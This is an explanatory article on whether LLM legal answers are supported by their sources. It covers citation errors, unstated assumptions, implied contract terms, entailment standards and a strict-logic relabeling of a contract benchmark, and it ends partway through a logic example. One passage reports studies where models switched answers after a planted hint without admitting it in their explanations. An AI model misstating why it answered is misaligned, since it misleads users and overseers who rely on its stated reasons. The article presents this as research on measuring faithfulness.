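# Faithfulness of large language model legal reasoning: separating supported inference from unstated assumptions

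## What it means for a legal source to support a conclusion

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that learn patterns from large collections of text and write answers to questions. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports that lawyers, judges and people who represent themselves in court increasingly use them to draft legal documents. An assertion in such a document needs a source, usually a contract clause, a section of a statute or an earlier judgment. Research on the faithfulness of legal reasoning examines whether the source supports the conclusion the model draws from it. The best-known failure is a citation to a case that does not exist, for which courts have sanctioned lawyers. *Bridging Legal Interpretation and Formal Logic* (Wang and Gilpin, 2026) identifies the central problem as a model drawing a conclusion from a real text that needs an extra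 assumption, and presenting it as if the text alone had settled it.

### Four errors on one clause

A single contract clause can show the difference. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen et al., 2026), a study of how LLMs reason about contracts, uses this one in its instructions to annotators: "The recipient shall not disclose confidential information to third parties." Suppose a supplier and a customer signed an agreement containing this clause, and the supplier later told the customer its prices at a meeting. The customer now asks an LLM whether it may repeat the prices to a rival supplier.

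The model writes a memo and, beside the clause, cites a 2019 US Supreme Court decision on the word "confidential". A requester had sought store-level figures on food-assistance spending under the Freedom of Information Act. According to the Department of Justice's summary, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media*, the Court held that commercial information is confidential under the Act at least where its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

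The memo might contain a *fabricated citation*, a reference to an authority that does not exist, such as "1 U.S. 200". A US case citation gives a volume number, a reporter (a published series of judgments, here the *United States Reports*) and the page on which the case begins. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* documents a tool that checks citations against some 18 million in a database called CourtListener. The documentation uses 1 U.S. 200 as its example of a failed search. The tool returns "not found", so a reader can detect the error in seconds.

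A *false quotation* passes that check. The model might cite *Argus Leader* correctly but quote the phrase "customarily and actually treated as secret by its owner", where the Court wrote "private" instead of "secret". The quotation is false even though the meaning hardly changes. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) reproduces a worse example from a real court filing. The filing gives the correct citation for *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a real case, but attributes to it a quotation about a lawyer's duty to monitor compliance that does not appear in the opinion. To catch a false quotation, someone has to obtain the opinion and search it for the exact words.

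A word search can seem to confirm a citation to a *misrepresented source*. For example, a model might cite *Argus Leader* for the rule that information is confidential only if its release would cause "substantial competitive harm". The phrase appears in the opinion because the Court was rejecting that requirement, which an earlier line of decisions had imposed. A reader will notice the error only by comparing the proposition with the passage.

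The remaining error can occur without a faulty citation. The model quotes the clause accurately and concludes that the customer may not repeat the prices. This follows only if prices spoken at a meeting count as "confidential information", which the clause does not define. That premise is an *unstated assumption*, a proposition that the conclusion needs but the source does not contain. To check for one, a reader can ask whether the conclusion could be false while the clause is in force and, if so, look for the missing proposition elsewhere in the agreement.

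An unstated assumption may be false. In *Convolve v. Compaq*, O'Malley (2013), writing for a US federal appeals court, described a confidentiality agreement between Convolve, a company with technology for quieter disk drives, and the drive maker Seagate. The agreement protected a spoken disclosure only if the speaker designated it confidential at the time and confirmed this in a written memorandum within twenty days. Convolve gave two presentations in 1999 and never confirmed in writing that their content was confidential. It argued that both sides had understood all their disclosures to be confidential anyway. The court refused to read the agreement that way because the wording was unambiguous, as the National Law Review reports, and the information lost any trade-secret status it might have had. An LLM that made the same assumption as Convolve would have given its user the wrong answer.

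A database lookup catches only fabricated citations because it doesn't check the quotation or the claim. The Free Law Project tool takes a volume, reporter and page, and returns the matching case. It does not look up statutes or contracts. A "not found" result means that CourtListener has no match, which could also happen with a real case missing from the collection. An invented case can also have a real case's citation, so a checker has to compare the names as well. Liu and colleagues found a model citing "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" at 995 F.2d 348, where the reporter prints *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

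Other researchers use different categories. For example, *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal research reports, separates failures of existence, fidelity and applicability.

### Entailed, contradicted, neutral

Researchers usually treat support as a relation between two texts. The *premise* is the source text, and the *hypothesis* is the statement that someone tests against it. The premise may guarantee the hypothesis (*entailment*), rule it out (*contradiction*), or settle neither (*neutral*). Wang and colleagues give the formal version. Write P for the premise and H for the hypothesis:

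- P entails H if "P and not H" cannot be true, in symbols if P ∧ ¬H is unsatisfiable.
- P contradicts H if "P and H" cannot be true, that is, if P ∧ H is unsatisfiable.
- Otherwise the label is neutral. Both combinations are possible.

For a contract clause, "P is true" means that the duty exists. It does not mean that anyone performs it. Here is how the definitions sort some statements about the confidentiality clause:

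| Hypothesis (H) | Can P and H both be true? | Can P be true and H false? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recipient has a duty not to disclose confidential information to third parties. | Yes | No | Entailed |
| The recipient may disclose confidential information to third parties. | No | Yes | Contradicted |
| The recipient has never disclosed confidential information to a third party. | Yes | Yes, since people breach contracts | Neutral |
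| The recipient may keep copies after the agreement ends. | Yes | Yes | Neutral |
| The recipient may not repeat the spoken prices to a rival supplier. | Yes | Yes, if speech falls outside the definition | Neutral |

Neutral thus covers both irrelevant and insufficient sources. The clause about disclosure is irrelevant to keeping copies, and relevant but insufficient for the spoken prices. Wang and colleagues give an example of insufficiency that is harder because the clause and the hypothesis sound like paraphrases. The clause restricts the recipient to using information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed", and the hypothesis restricts use to the purposes stated in the agreement. They mean the same thing only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, which the clause does not establish.

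In the same notation, an unstated assumption is a proposition A, compatible with P, such that P ∧ ¬H is satisfiable but P ∧ A ∧ ¬H is not. Some such A exists for any neutral hypothesis, because H itself would qualify. When the text is relevant but insufficient, a much smaller addition is enough. "Spoken prices count as confidential information" is a modest claim about one term, and the conclusion follows from it and the clause if we also assume that the rival supplier is a "third party". Nobody would dispute that second assumption, but the entailment still requires it. For the right to keep copies, the added sentence would have to supply the entire conclusion.

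An assumption can also be a general rule. If the memo relies on *Argus Leader* to interpret the contract, its conclusion depends on the rule that a word in a private agreement has the meaning the Supreme Court gave that word in a statute about government records. A rule like this, which justifies the step from the facts to the conclusion, is called a *warrant*.

The formal test runs in one direction. Under the annotation guideline of Wang and colleagues, a duty to disclose to affiliates entails a permission to do so, but the permission neither entails nor contradicts the duty. The test also assumes that the premise is consistent. If two clauses of the premise P directly conflict, no situation makes P true, so the definitions make every hypothesis both entailed and contradicted.

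The test is also stricter than the one long used in work on language processing, where a text entails a statement if a typical reader would infer that the statement is most likely true. A reader in business might well infer that the spoken prices are covered. Interpreting an "entailed" label therefore requires knowing which test the annotators applied. Under the strict test, a model that labels the spoken-prices hypothesis as entailed commits *over-entailment*, which means it treats missing support as present.

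### Holdings, pinpoint pages and signals

The three labels also apply to judgments, but not everything in a judgment has the same force. LawProse's *Acknowledging dictum* defines a *holding* as a ruling on a point of law that the appellate court needed in order to decide the case. The rest of the opinion is *dictum*, which can still persuade later courts. The boundary is contested, and in *Defining Dicta* Abramowicz and Stearns criticise the most influential definitions before offering their own.

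The holding in *Argus Leader* entails that the grocery figures were confidential under the Act, and the opinion contradicts the claim that confidentiality requires substantial competitive harm. The Court also asked whether private information loses its protection when the owner gives it to the government with no assurance of secrecy, but left the question open because the grocers had received such an assurance. The opinion is therefore neutral toward both answers, and a memo that attributes either answer to the Court goes beyond the source. This mistake is easy to make because the opinion discusses the question.

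A *pinpoint citation*, or pincite, gives the exact page that is supposed to support a proposition. In "217 F.R.D. 309, 322", the *Zubulake* opinion begins on page 309 and the pinpoint is page 322. Verma notes that a case can be relevant in general even though the cited page doesn't support the specific claim. Liu and colleagues quote a federal court in Ohio that warned it would disregard case citations without pinpoints.

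American legal writing has a convention for marking inferential steps. Miller (2026), in *Bluebook Signals Explained*, a Georgetown Law handout, illustrates it with *Estelle v. Gamble*, a Supreme Court case on prisoners' right to medical care. A writer who paraphrases the holding cites the case with no introductory word, which means that the source directly supports the proposition. If the writer instead argues that a particular client is entitled to treatment, *see* goes before the citation, because the opinion contains nothing about the client and the reader must infer that the rule applies to him. *Cf.* marks a more distant inference, by analogy, such as citing a decision about a broken arm for a claim about a broken leg.

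In law, it is acceptable to draw a conclusion that the source does not state directly, but it is an error to cite the source as direct support for it. The signal *See* indicates that the conclusion depends on an inference but does not state what the inference is, so a careful lawyer can follow the citation convention and still leave the reader to find the assumption.

### Correct law, missing support

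A legal conclusion can be correct even when the cited source does not support it. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a study of commercial legal research tools, therefore separates *correctness* from *groundedness*. Its example is the statement that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, which was correct when the study was written and was supported by *Obergefell v. Hodges*. If the same statement cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, it is still correct, but the cited case does not support it. The study calls such an answer misgrounded and counts it as a hallucination, along with answers that are false.

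The gap is subtler with contracts. Wang and Gilpin point out that a legally sound conclusion may be formally invalid because the document doesn't contain the norm behind it. For example, lawyers understand contractual duties to exclude illegal conduct, even without a clause to that effect. Courts supply such unwritten content through doctrines such as implied terms. A conclusion that rests on one of these doctrines can be good law, but its support comes from the doctrine, so a memo that cites only the clause directs the reader to the wrong source.

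An answer can also follow its source and be wrong. Magesh and colleagues reproduce an exchange in which a research tool relied on a real case describing the abortion standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had since overruled. Their definition of groundedness also excludes such answers, because it requires the source to be the governing law. *Source faithfulness* is narrower and requires only that the conclusion claim no more than the source supports, whether or not the source is governing law.

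The tools in that study use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which the system searches a database for documents relevant to the question, then gives them to the LLM along with the question. Having real documents to work from should reduce fabricated citations, but it does much less to address unstated assumptions. When the customer pastes in the confidentiality clause, the model already has the relevant text, but the question about spoken prices remains open.

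### Two senses of faithfulness

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) records two meanings of "faithfulness" in this literature. In older work on text generation, an output is faithful if the input supports it (*source faithfulness*). In work on models that write out their reasoning, an explanation is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer, so that the reasons the model states are the ones its answer depends on (*reasoning faithfulness*).

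An answer can be faithful to the source without the stated reasoning being faithful to the model, and the reverse is also possible. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) tested models by adding cues to multiple-choice questions, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D". Models sometimes switched to the suggested answer, and the test checked whether their explanations acknowledged the cue's influence. Suppose a model is given the confidentiality clause with a similar cue favoring "no", and is asked whether the recipient may disclose confidential information to a third party. The model answers no and quotes the clause, which entails that answer. If it would have answered yes without the cue, and its explanation omits the cue, the answer is faithful to the source but the stated reasoning is not faithful to the model.

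The spoken prices are an example of the reverse case. A model asked about them might reply that the clause forbids disclosure and explain that companies normally regard their prices as secret. If its answer does depend on that belief, the explanation accurately describes the model's reasoning, but the conclusion still goes beyond what the clause supports.

Source faithfulness and reasoning faithfulness require different evidence. Anyone who has the clause and the conclusion can test source faithfulness without access to the model. Reasoning faithfulness concerns a process that nobody observes directly, so researchers measure it through proxies such as the planted cue. These proxies rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that their results can vary across tasks and models.

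## When the law allows conclusions the text does not state

Courts sometimes enforce duties that a contract does not state, so a lawyer who never looked beyond its text would give bad advice. But readers may not add whatever propositions they like. Who may add one, and on what grounds, depends on what is missing.

### Implied terms

The standard American example is a 1917 judgment of New York's highest court. The fashion designer Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon, gave Otis Wood the exclusive right to place her endorsements on other people's products and to market her own designs. Wood would pay her half of any profits. She then endorsed fabrics, dresses and hats without telling him and kept the money. When Wood sued, she argued that they had no contract because he had not bound himself to do anything.

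In *Wood v. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon*, Cardozo (1917) conceded that Wood had not promised "in so many words" to make reasonable efforts, but held that the agreement implied such a promise. The agreement barred Lady Duff-Gordon from using any other agent for at least a year, and its opening recital described Wood's business organization as suited to placing her endorsements. Above all, her only payment was a share of the profits, so she would get nothing if Wood did nothing.

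Under the strict test the label is still neutral. Let P be the written agreement and H the statement that Wood must make reasonable efforts. An agent could hold the exclusive right, make no effort and have no profits to share, so P ∧ ¬H is satisfiable. The reasons Cardozo gave for the 4–3 majority are evidence of what the parties intended. One was Wood's promise to account monthly for money received. The lower court had objected that this promise was worthless unless he already had a duty to earn some. Cardozo agreed, but thought it still helped to show that the parties had duties in mind.

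Cardozo borrowed his test from an English case, *The Moorcock* (1889), in which Lord Justice Bowen implied a term to give a transaction the "business efficacy" that both sides must have intended. *The Challenge of Principled Gap-Filling* discusses it alongside Lord Justice MacKinnon's test in *Shirlaw v. Southern Foundries* (1939). MacKinnon imagined an officious bystander suggesting an express provision during the negotiations. The provision goes without saying if the parties would "testily suppress him with a common 'Oh, of course!'"

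Shirlaw was managing director of a company whose new owners removed him from the board after a takeover. Only a director could be managing director, so he lost that job too. The defense was that nobody had dismissed him as managing director. According to a case note, *Shirlaw v Southern Foundries*, the Court of Appeal implied a term that the company would not make it impossible for him to perform his contract. Another summary, *Shirlaw v Southern Foundries (1926) Ltd*, quotes MacKinnon's modest claim for his test for implied terms, that a judge who implied only terms that passed it "could not be held to be wrong", and the court's warning against implying terms too readily.

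The UK Supreme Court heeded that warning in *Marks and Spencer v. BNP Paribas* (2015). The retailer had paid a quarter's rent in advance, then ended its lease partway through the quarter and asked for the balance back. The lease did not provide for a refund. Osborne Clarke's *Implied terms* reports that the trial judge implied one, the Court of Appeal reversed the decision, and the Supreme Court unanimously agreed with the Court of Appeal. A summary by the law firm CMS lists the conditions that the court approved. An implied term must be:

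- reasonable and equitable
- necessary for business efficacy
- so obvious that it goes without saying
- capable of clear expression
- consistent with every express term.

Fenwick Elliott's *Marks and Spencer plc v BNP Paribas Securities Services Trust Company (Jersey)* adds that Lord Neuberger, who gave the leading judgment, thought either necessity or obviousness could be enough, and that assessing necessity "involves a value judgment". Fairness alone is not enough, so an LLM would have made the trial judge's mistake if it had told the retailer it could recover the rent because it seems unreasonable to keep money for weeks when the retailer was not in occupation. Convolve, the disk-drive company that wanted protection for spoken disclosures, would also have failed on the last condition, because its agreement expressly required written confirmation.

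### Default rules, and where interpretation stops

Courts can imply some terms without studying the particular bargain. *Belize It or Not* (2016) distinguishes terms implied in fact, like Wood's promise, from terms implied in law, which are default rules for every contract of a certain type. For example, under the Uniform Commercial Code, the model sales law that US states have enacted, the place of delivery is normally the seller's place of business unless the parties agree otherwise. If a contract doesn't specify the place of delivery, the buyer can conclude that it must collect the goods. This follows from the contract and the code together, not from the contract alone, provided nothing else in the deal displaces the default.

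*Gap filling* covers both ways of supplying a missing term. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) place it within an old distinction between *interpretation*, which determines what the words mean, and *construction*, which determines their legal effect, including on questions the parties never considered. Francis Lieber wrote in 1839 that construction begins where interpretation "ceases to avail". Lawyers care about the boundary because, when the text does not settle a question, a judge might apply personal preferences and attribute them to the parties.

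English judges have disagreed about whether implied terms are part of a contract's meaning. Lord Hoffmann treated implication as part of working out what the document would reasonably mean when read against its background. Clifford Chance's *contractual terms will only be implied if necessary* (2015) says the Marks and Spencer judgment ended that view, because the court held that implication and interpretation are different exercises. The disagreement affects what counts as a faithful citation. A memo can cite the contract alone for an implied term if the term is part of the contract's meaning, but otherwise it must also cite the doctrine and explain why its conditions hold.

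Arbel and Hoffman doubt that a contract's text stops being informative as early as lawyers assume, because language models could often predict a term that the researchers had removed from a real contract. They point out that a reader filling a gap can draw on the text of the deal, the pattern of other deals, the law's defaults and the reader's own views about what is right. A correct prediction doesn't show which of these produced it, or that the parties are bound by the predicted term. Even if refund clauses were common in commercial leases, a court applying the 2015 test would refuse to imply one that the lease could work without.

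### A canon of construction as a hidden premise

Statutes have their own conventions for reading beyond the words. Lawyers call them *canons of construction*, and one of the best known is *expressio unius est exclusio alterius*: to mention one thing is to exclude others. Suppose a city ordinance provides that guide dogs and hearing dogs may enter the public library. Rex is a pet. Most readers would conclude that Rex must stay outside, and their reasoning has four lines:

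1. If a dog is a guide dog or a hearing dog, it may enter. (The ordinance.)
2. Rex is neither. (A fact.)
3. A dog may enter *only if* it is a guide dog or a hearing dog. (Unstated.)
4. Rex may not enter.

Lines 1 and 2 do not entail line 4. A rule that admits two kinds of dog does not determine whether other kinds are admitted, just as "members may use the pool" leaves open whether guests may. Line 3 changes "if" to "only if", and line 4 then follows.

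The canon allows the reader to add line 3, but only as a presumption. In *Barnhart v. Peabody Coal* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that the canon applies only when the listed items belong together in a way that makes the omission look deliberate. If another section of the ordinance admitted all leashed animals, line 3 would be false, and the sentence about guide dogs might only exempt them from the leash. When an LLM quotes the ordinance and excludes Rex, its answer depends on the assumption that no such section exists.

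### Conclusions that a later fact can defeat

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin designed a scheme for arguments of this kind. Soares de Lima, Casanova and Furtado (2026), in *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods*, recount Toulmin's example of Harry, who was born in Bermuda and is therefore, presumably, a British subject. The same parts can describe the question about the spoken prices:

| Part | Harry | The spoken prices |
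|---|---|---|
| Data | Harry was born in Bermuda. | The agreement forbids disclosing confidential information, and the supplier stated its prices at a meeting. |
| Claim | Harry is a British subject. | The customer may not repeat the prices to a rival supplier. |
| Warrant | A man born in Bermuda is a British subject. | Prices given in a business meeting are confidential information. |
| Qualifier | Presumably | Presumably |
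| Rebuttal | Unless both his parents were aliens, or he has become an American citizen | Unless the agreement protects only written disclosures, or the prices were already public |

The memo that quotes the clause and states the answer contains the data and the claim but omits the warrant, the qualifier and the rebuttal. From the last two, the customer would have learned what to check. An argument with an unstated premise is called an *enthymeme*. Judges write them too, and even trained readers find it hard to locate the gap. In *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (Brena, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026), two law students rarely agreed on where a tax opinion needed an implicit intermediate conclusion.

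Soares de Lima and colleagues stress that a legal warrant usually comes from a statute or other official provision and can differ between countries. Harry's case depends on which state's nationality law applies. When a model omits the warrant, the reader cannot tell whether the warrant came from the right jurisdiction.

The rebuttals make the argument *defeasible*, meaning that a new fact can defeat a conclusion that was sound on the facts known before. Harry's birth certificate supports the claim well until someone produces evidence that both his parents were aliens. Classical entailment does not allow this because it is *monotonic*. If P entails H, then P together with any further statement Q also entails H. Adding a condition can only remove situations, so if no situation makes P ∧ ¬H true, then none makes P ∧ Q ∧ ¬H true.

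One remedy is to write the exceptions into the rule, so that a man born in Bermuda is a British subject if at least one of his parents was not an alien and he has not become an American citizen. The logic is then classical again, but the birth certificate is no longer enough. It establishes neither of the new conditions, so the result is neutral until someone investigates them. Toulmin's list of exceptions is also open-ended, so a complete rule may be impossible to write.

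Another remedy is the *closed-world assumption*, under which a program treats a statement as false if it is neither in the program's database nor derivable from its rules. The program then treats Harry as a British subject until somebody records a fact that disqualifies him. Soares de Lima and colleagues compare this to criminal procedure, where a defendant is not guilty unless the prosecution proves otherwise. A court can reason from missing evidence because the law assigns the burden of proof and each side has had a chance to speak. This does not justify an LLM that has seen two pages of a forty-page agreement in assuming that the other thirty-eight contain no exception.

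### Four kinds of assumption

Unstated assumptions in legal work fall roughly into four kinds, and different people have authority to settle them. The examples below all concern the confidentiality agreement.

| What is missing | Example | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Word meaning | "Confidential information" includes spoken prices. | The parties, in a definition; otherwise a court interpreting the agreement |
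| Background law | The duty of secrecy does not forbid testimony that a court orders. | Legislatures and courts; the lawyer cites the authority |
| Commercial practice | Suppliers in this trade treat price quotations as secret. | The party relying on the practice, who must prove it |
| Missing fact | The supplier confirmed the prices in writing within twenty days. | Whoever has the records; in court, usually the party with the burden of proof |

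The kinds overlap. A trade practice can fix the meaning of a word, as when a baker's "dozen" means thirteen, and an implied term depends on background law for its test and on facts about the deal to satisfy that test. But sorting them is useful because it determines what a reviewer should do next. To settle a word's meaning, the reviewer should look at the rest of the agreement. A gap in background law calls for legal research, which an LLM with a good database can assist. For commercial practice, a model may have learned a lot about how businesses usually behave, but the Uniform Commercial Code requires a party to prove a usage of trade as a fact. A model can't find out by reading whether somebody sent a memorandum, so it can only ask.

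### The dispute over textual inference

Language researchers had a similar argument in 2005, when a group led by Ido Dagan launched the Recognizing Textual Entailment challenge, a contest in which programs judged whether one short text followed from another. The organizers used a looser test than strict logical entailment. They asked what a typical reader would infer, and they allowed common background knowledge.

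*Natural Language Inference* (MacCartney, 2009) gives the example "Several airlines polled saw costs grow more than expected". An ordinary reader will accept from this that some companies in the poll reported cost increases. The conclusion does not strictly follow, because a company can see its costs rise without reporting it. The difference is negligible for a news search but could decide a lawsuit over a duty to report costs.

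Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005) objected that the contest treated different kinds of inference as one. Some of its pairs depended on world knowledge that not every speaker has, and the organizers had not defined how much of it a program could use. Zaenen and her colleagues wanted annotators to separate genuine entailments from conclusions that a speaker merely suggests or takes for granted. Manning (2006) opposed drawing such boundaries. His talk abstract, *Robust Textual Inference*, described the task as drawing conclusions "as a human would", with whatever common sense that requires. He also worried that examples built to isolate one type of inference would produce systems that failed on natural text.

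Crouch, Karttunen and Zaenen replied in 2006 that research needed both natural and constructed examples. A scheme that Crouch and others had already developed for AQUAINT, a US government research program, offered a practical compromise. Annotators marked whether the statement was true, false or unknown given the text, whether the inference was strict or only plausible, and whether it relied on knowledge of language or of the world. The spoken-prices conclusion might be labeled "true, plausible, world", which is more informative than "entailed" or "neutral". For legal work, the scheme would need to include at least one more source of knowledge, the law.

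Philosophers have since found fault with both standards. In *Defining Textual Entailment*, Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018) point out that strict implication is too narrow because it excludes the inference from "There are Algerians in Paris" to "There are Algerians in France", since Paris could come to belong to another country. They also reject defining entailment by what readers *would* infer, and instead define it by what a typical reader would be *justified* in inferring. They show that the resulting relation is nonmonotonic, like legal argument.

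"Justified" is the better word for law, where an inference that many people draw can still be wrong. But the typical reader is the wrong judge, because a layperson would not know about business efficacy or that a default rule fixes the place of delivery. The contest is also a limited model for legal work because it excluded many disputed cases, which lawyers are paid to handle. In its second year the organizers removed 18.2% of the test pairs because annotators disagreed about them, and later discarded others as controversial, too difficult or redundant.

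### Two kinds of correctness

Wang and Gilpin hold that legal interpretation and formal logic are different modes of reasoning, and that neither is simply a more rigorous version of the other. When they relabeled contract examples under the strict test, many changed from entailment to neutral. They do not call the original labels errors, because the lawyers who assigned them had reasonably relied on background law and context.

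If the ordinance's line 3 or the commercial code's delivery rule is added as a premise, the legal conclusion becomes formally valid. One could therefore argue that there is only one kind of correctness, applied to two sets of premises. This works well for default rules, which are already written down. It works less well for *Wood*, where all the difficulty was in deciding whether to imply the promise. Seven judges read the same document and split four to three on that question, and once it was decided, the remaining deduction was trivial. Formal logic can verify that an assumption is sufficient for the conclusion, but whether the law permits the assumption is a separate question, and to that extent Wang and Gilpin are right.

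The legal theorists Mireille Hildebrandt and Laurence Diver are concerned about formal rules replacing legal language altogether. Hildebrandt argues that because law is written in natural language, its meaning stays open to argument, and people affected by a reading can contest it in court. Diver makes a related point that software rules take effect when the program runs, which leaves no time for anyone to interpret them differently. This problem arises when an engineer who wants a definite answer encodes "confidential information includes speech" as an axiom and every later user inherits it. A neutral label avoids the problem because it leaves the question open.

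How strict the standard should be therefore depends on the task. A strict standard suits checking whether a citation directly supports a sentence, because the writer has claimed that the source needs no added assumptions. It also suits drafting and reviewing contracts before signature. If the retailer's lawyers had asked before signing whether their lease guaranteed a refund, "neutral" would have been the ideal answer, because one more sentence in the lease would have fixed the problem. A strict standard also produces some trivial warnings, such as a reminder that nobody has proved that a rival supplier is a "third party".

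Once a contract is signed, the client wants to know what a court would do. A strict checker would have found no promise by Wood to make efforts in his contract. Lady Duff-Gordon argued the same and lost, because the court implied one. Advice therefore has to include the implied terms, defaults and canons that a court would apply, and estimate how likely it is to apply them. The strict test still helps identify the proposition that the advice depends on, so that the lawyer can argue for it and the client can see that it might fail.

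## Contract clauses relabelled under strict logic and tested with a solver

A typical reader's judgment of a clause can differ from the result of the strict test, as it does for the spoken prices. In a study presented at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Wang and colleagues tried to measure how often this happens in real contracts and which of the two standards LLMs follow. They relabeled several hundred contract examples under the strict test and gave them to five models. They also had each model translate the examples into logic, and compared its answers with those of a solver, a program that works out what a set of formulas implies.

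### The original labels

The examples come from a collection of 607 non-disclosure agreements, contracts in which a company promises to keep another's information secret. Koreeda and Manning (2021), in *ContractNLI*, report that they found 375 of them through Google searches and took the rest from EDGAR, the US securities regulator's database of company filings. They tested every agreement against the same 17 hypotheses. Four of these matter here, in shortened form:

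- *Verbal information:* confidential information may include what someone says aloud.
- *Limited use:* the recipient must not use the information for purposes that the agreement does not state.
- *Sharing with employees:* the recipient may share some of the information with some of its employees.
- *Retention:* the recipient may keep some of the information even after returning or destroying the rest.

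Annotators compared each hypothesis with the whole agreement and labeled it entailed, contradicted or "not mentioned". For the first two labels, they also marked the passages that justified the choice. The passages had to be short but make sense on their own.

One computational linguist did most of the labeling. Two workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, helped by marking passages, which the linguist then reviewed. Paralegals checked the hypotheses, and Koreeda (2022), in *Embracing the power of linguistics to transform legal and RegTech*, reports that the team also consulted attorneys. Wang and Gilpin credit the original labels to "legally trained annotators", which overstates the lawyers' part in the labeling. According to Stanford NLP's *contract nli*, the dataset's official page, each agreement has a single annotation, so nobody can calculate how often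 two annotators would have agreed.

The annotators worked from a guideline that gave examples for each hypothesis. A case that Koreeda and Manning discuss suggests how much inference they allowed. They treat a clause permitting access to confidential information "only to its Representatives" as entailing that the recipient may share information with employees, but they require a definition of "Representatives" before concluding that it may share with outside advisers. A strict reader would want the definition for employees too, since an agreement could define Representatives as the company's outside lawyers. Koreeda and Manning's approach is close to the typical-reader test that Manning defended in 2006.

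The name of the third label may also have encouraged annotators to rely on inference. Koreeda and Manning use "not mentioned" as another term for neutral, but a contract can mention a subject without settling the question. An annotator who finds a clause restricting use must either label the limited-use hypothesis entailed or say that the agreement does not mention it. The second answer sounds wrong even when the clause does not establish the hypothesis.

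The exact wording of a hypothesis also mattered less than it would in a logic problem. Koreeda and Manning trained one version of their model with each hypothesis replaced by an arbitrary symbol, so that the model could learn only which passages usually went with which symbol. The larger model's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 84.9%. The labels seem to work largely as categories, such as "this agreement limits use". Categories are enough for Koreeda's intended use, which was to alert a company when an incoming contract departs from its policy, but a clause can belong to a category without entailing the hypothesis as worded.

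### Relabeling under the strict test

Wang and colleagues told their annotators to rely only on the premise and to ignore legal knowledge and business practice. For example, a clause that lets a provider terminate an agreement does not entail that the provider must give notice, even if notice periods are common. The annotators had to label an example neutral and flag it for review if it was ambiguous, badly worded or dependent on a missing definition.

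The result was 109 changed labels. The published figures give the changes and the final totals, and subtraction supplies the rest of this table:

| Original label | Now entailed | Now contradicted | Now neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed | 138 | 1 | 71 | 210 |
| Contradicted | 1 | 47 | 18 | 66 |
| Not mentioned | 14 | 4 | 206 | 224 |
| Total | 153 | 52 | 295 | 500 |

About a third of the original entailments became neutral (71 of 210), while only 14 examples moved the other way.

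The reported dataset sizes are inconsistent. Wang and colleagues write that they relabeled 400 examples, but their final labels add up to 500. They report enlarging the set to 610 by adding *minimal pairs*, slightly altered hypotheses that the premise does entail or contradict. If they added 110 of these and none was neutral, the 610 examples would still include 295 neutral ones, or 48%, which matches the score they report for a program that always gives the most common answer. An original set of 500 therefore fits the figures, but the 400 remains unexplained. The changed labels are 22% of 500 examples, or 27% if the true number was 400.

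Two annotators applying the strict test agreed on 81% of the examples, so they disagreed with each other nearly as often as the strict labels differ from the original ones. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.627, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures imply that the annotators would have agreed on about 49% by chance, since (0.81 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.627. Most of their disagreements were about whether an example was entailed or neutral, and a logician decided those cases. Random disagreement would not move 71 examples one way and 14 the other, but the instruction to label doubtful cases neutral could account for part of the imbalance.

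Another part may come from the length of the premise. The original annotators had the whole agreement, but the premises in the examples that Wang and colleagues print are only one or two sentences long, and the researchers leave document-level reasoning to future work. A short premise can omit a definition given on page one. Many agreements also open by describing the deal the parties are discussing, and an annotator who had read that description could reasonably conclude that the agreement stated the purpose of the disclosure. The original label would then depend on the rest of the contract, not on background law. A short premise can also omit exceptions. In 44% of the agreements they checked, Koreeda and Manning found at least one exception in a different passage from the rule it qualified.

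Choosing an excerpt is also harder for the "not mentioned" examples, because they have no marked passage. *LegalBench* (2023), a large collection of legal tests for LLMs, also recast ContractNLI with short excerpts, and for these examples it used passages that belonged to other hypotheses. It then merged the "not mentioned" and contradicted examples into one "unsupported" class, so a model's score on this task does not show whether it can distinguish a hypothesis the contract doesn't mention from one it contradicts.

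For these reasons, the 71 changes are weak evidence of how often lawyers rely on unstated law, although Wang and Gilpin interpret them that way. The changes are better evidence that a standard contract benchmark gives models credit for some conclusions that the quoted clause does not establish.

### A clause in first-order logic

The limited-use hypothesis shows what the strict test requires. The clause tells the recipient to use confidential information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". First-order logic represents this with *predicates*, which are true or false of particular things, and the symbol ∀, which means "for every". Let x be a piece of information and p a purpose:

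- C(x): x is confidential information.
- D(x, p): the supplier disclosed x for purpose p.
- S(p): the agreement states purpose p.
- F(x, p): the agreement forbids the recipient to use x for p.

The premise and the hypothesis become:

- P: ∀x ∀p [(C(x) ∧ ¬D(x, p)) → F(x, p)]
- H: ∀x ∀p [(C(x) ∧ ¬S(p)) → F(x, p)]

P and H both forbid every use outside a set of purposes. In P these are the purposes of the disclosure (D), and in H they are the purposes that the agreement states (S). The formulas are otherwise identical, and nothing in P connects D to S.

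To show that P does not entail H, we need a situation in which P is true and H is false. Suppose the supplier gives the customer a price list, a, so that the customer can assess a joint venture, j. The agreement mentions a possible supply contract but not a joint venture, and no other clause restricts this use.

| Statement | Value |
|---|---|
| C(a): the price list is confidential. | True |
| D(a, j): the supplier disclosed it for assessing the joint venture. | True |
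| S(j): the agreement states that purpose. | False |
| F(a, j): the agreement forbids this use. | False |

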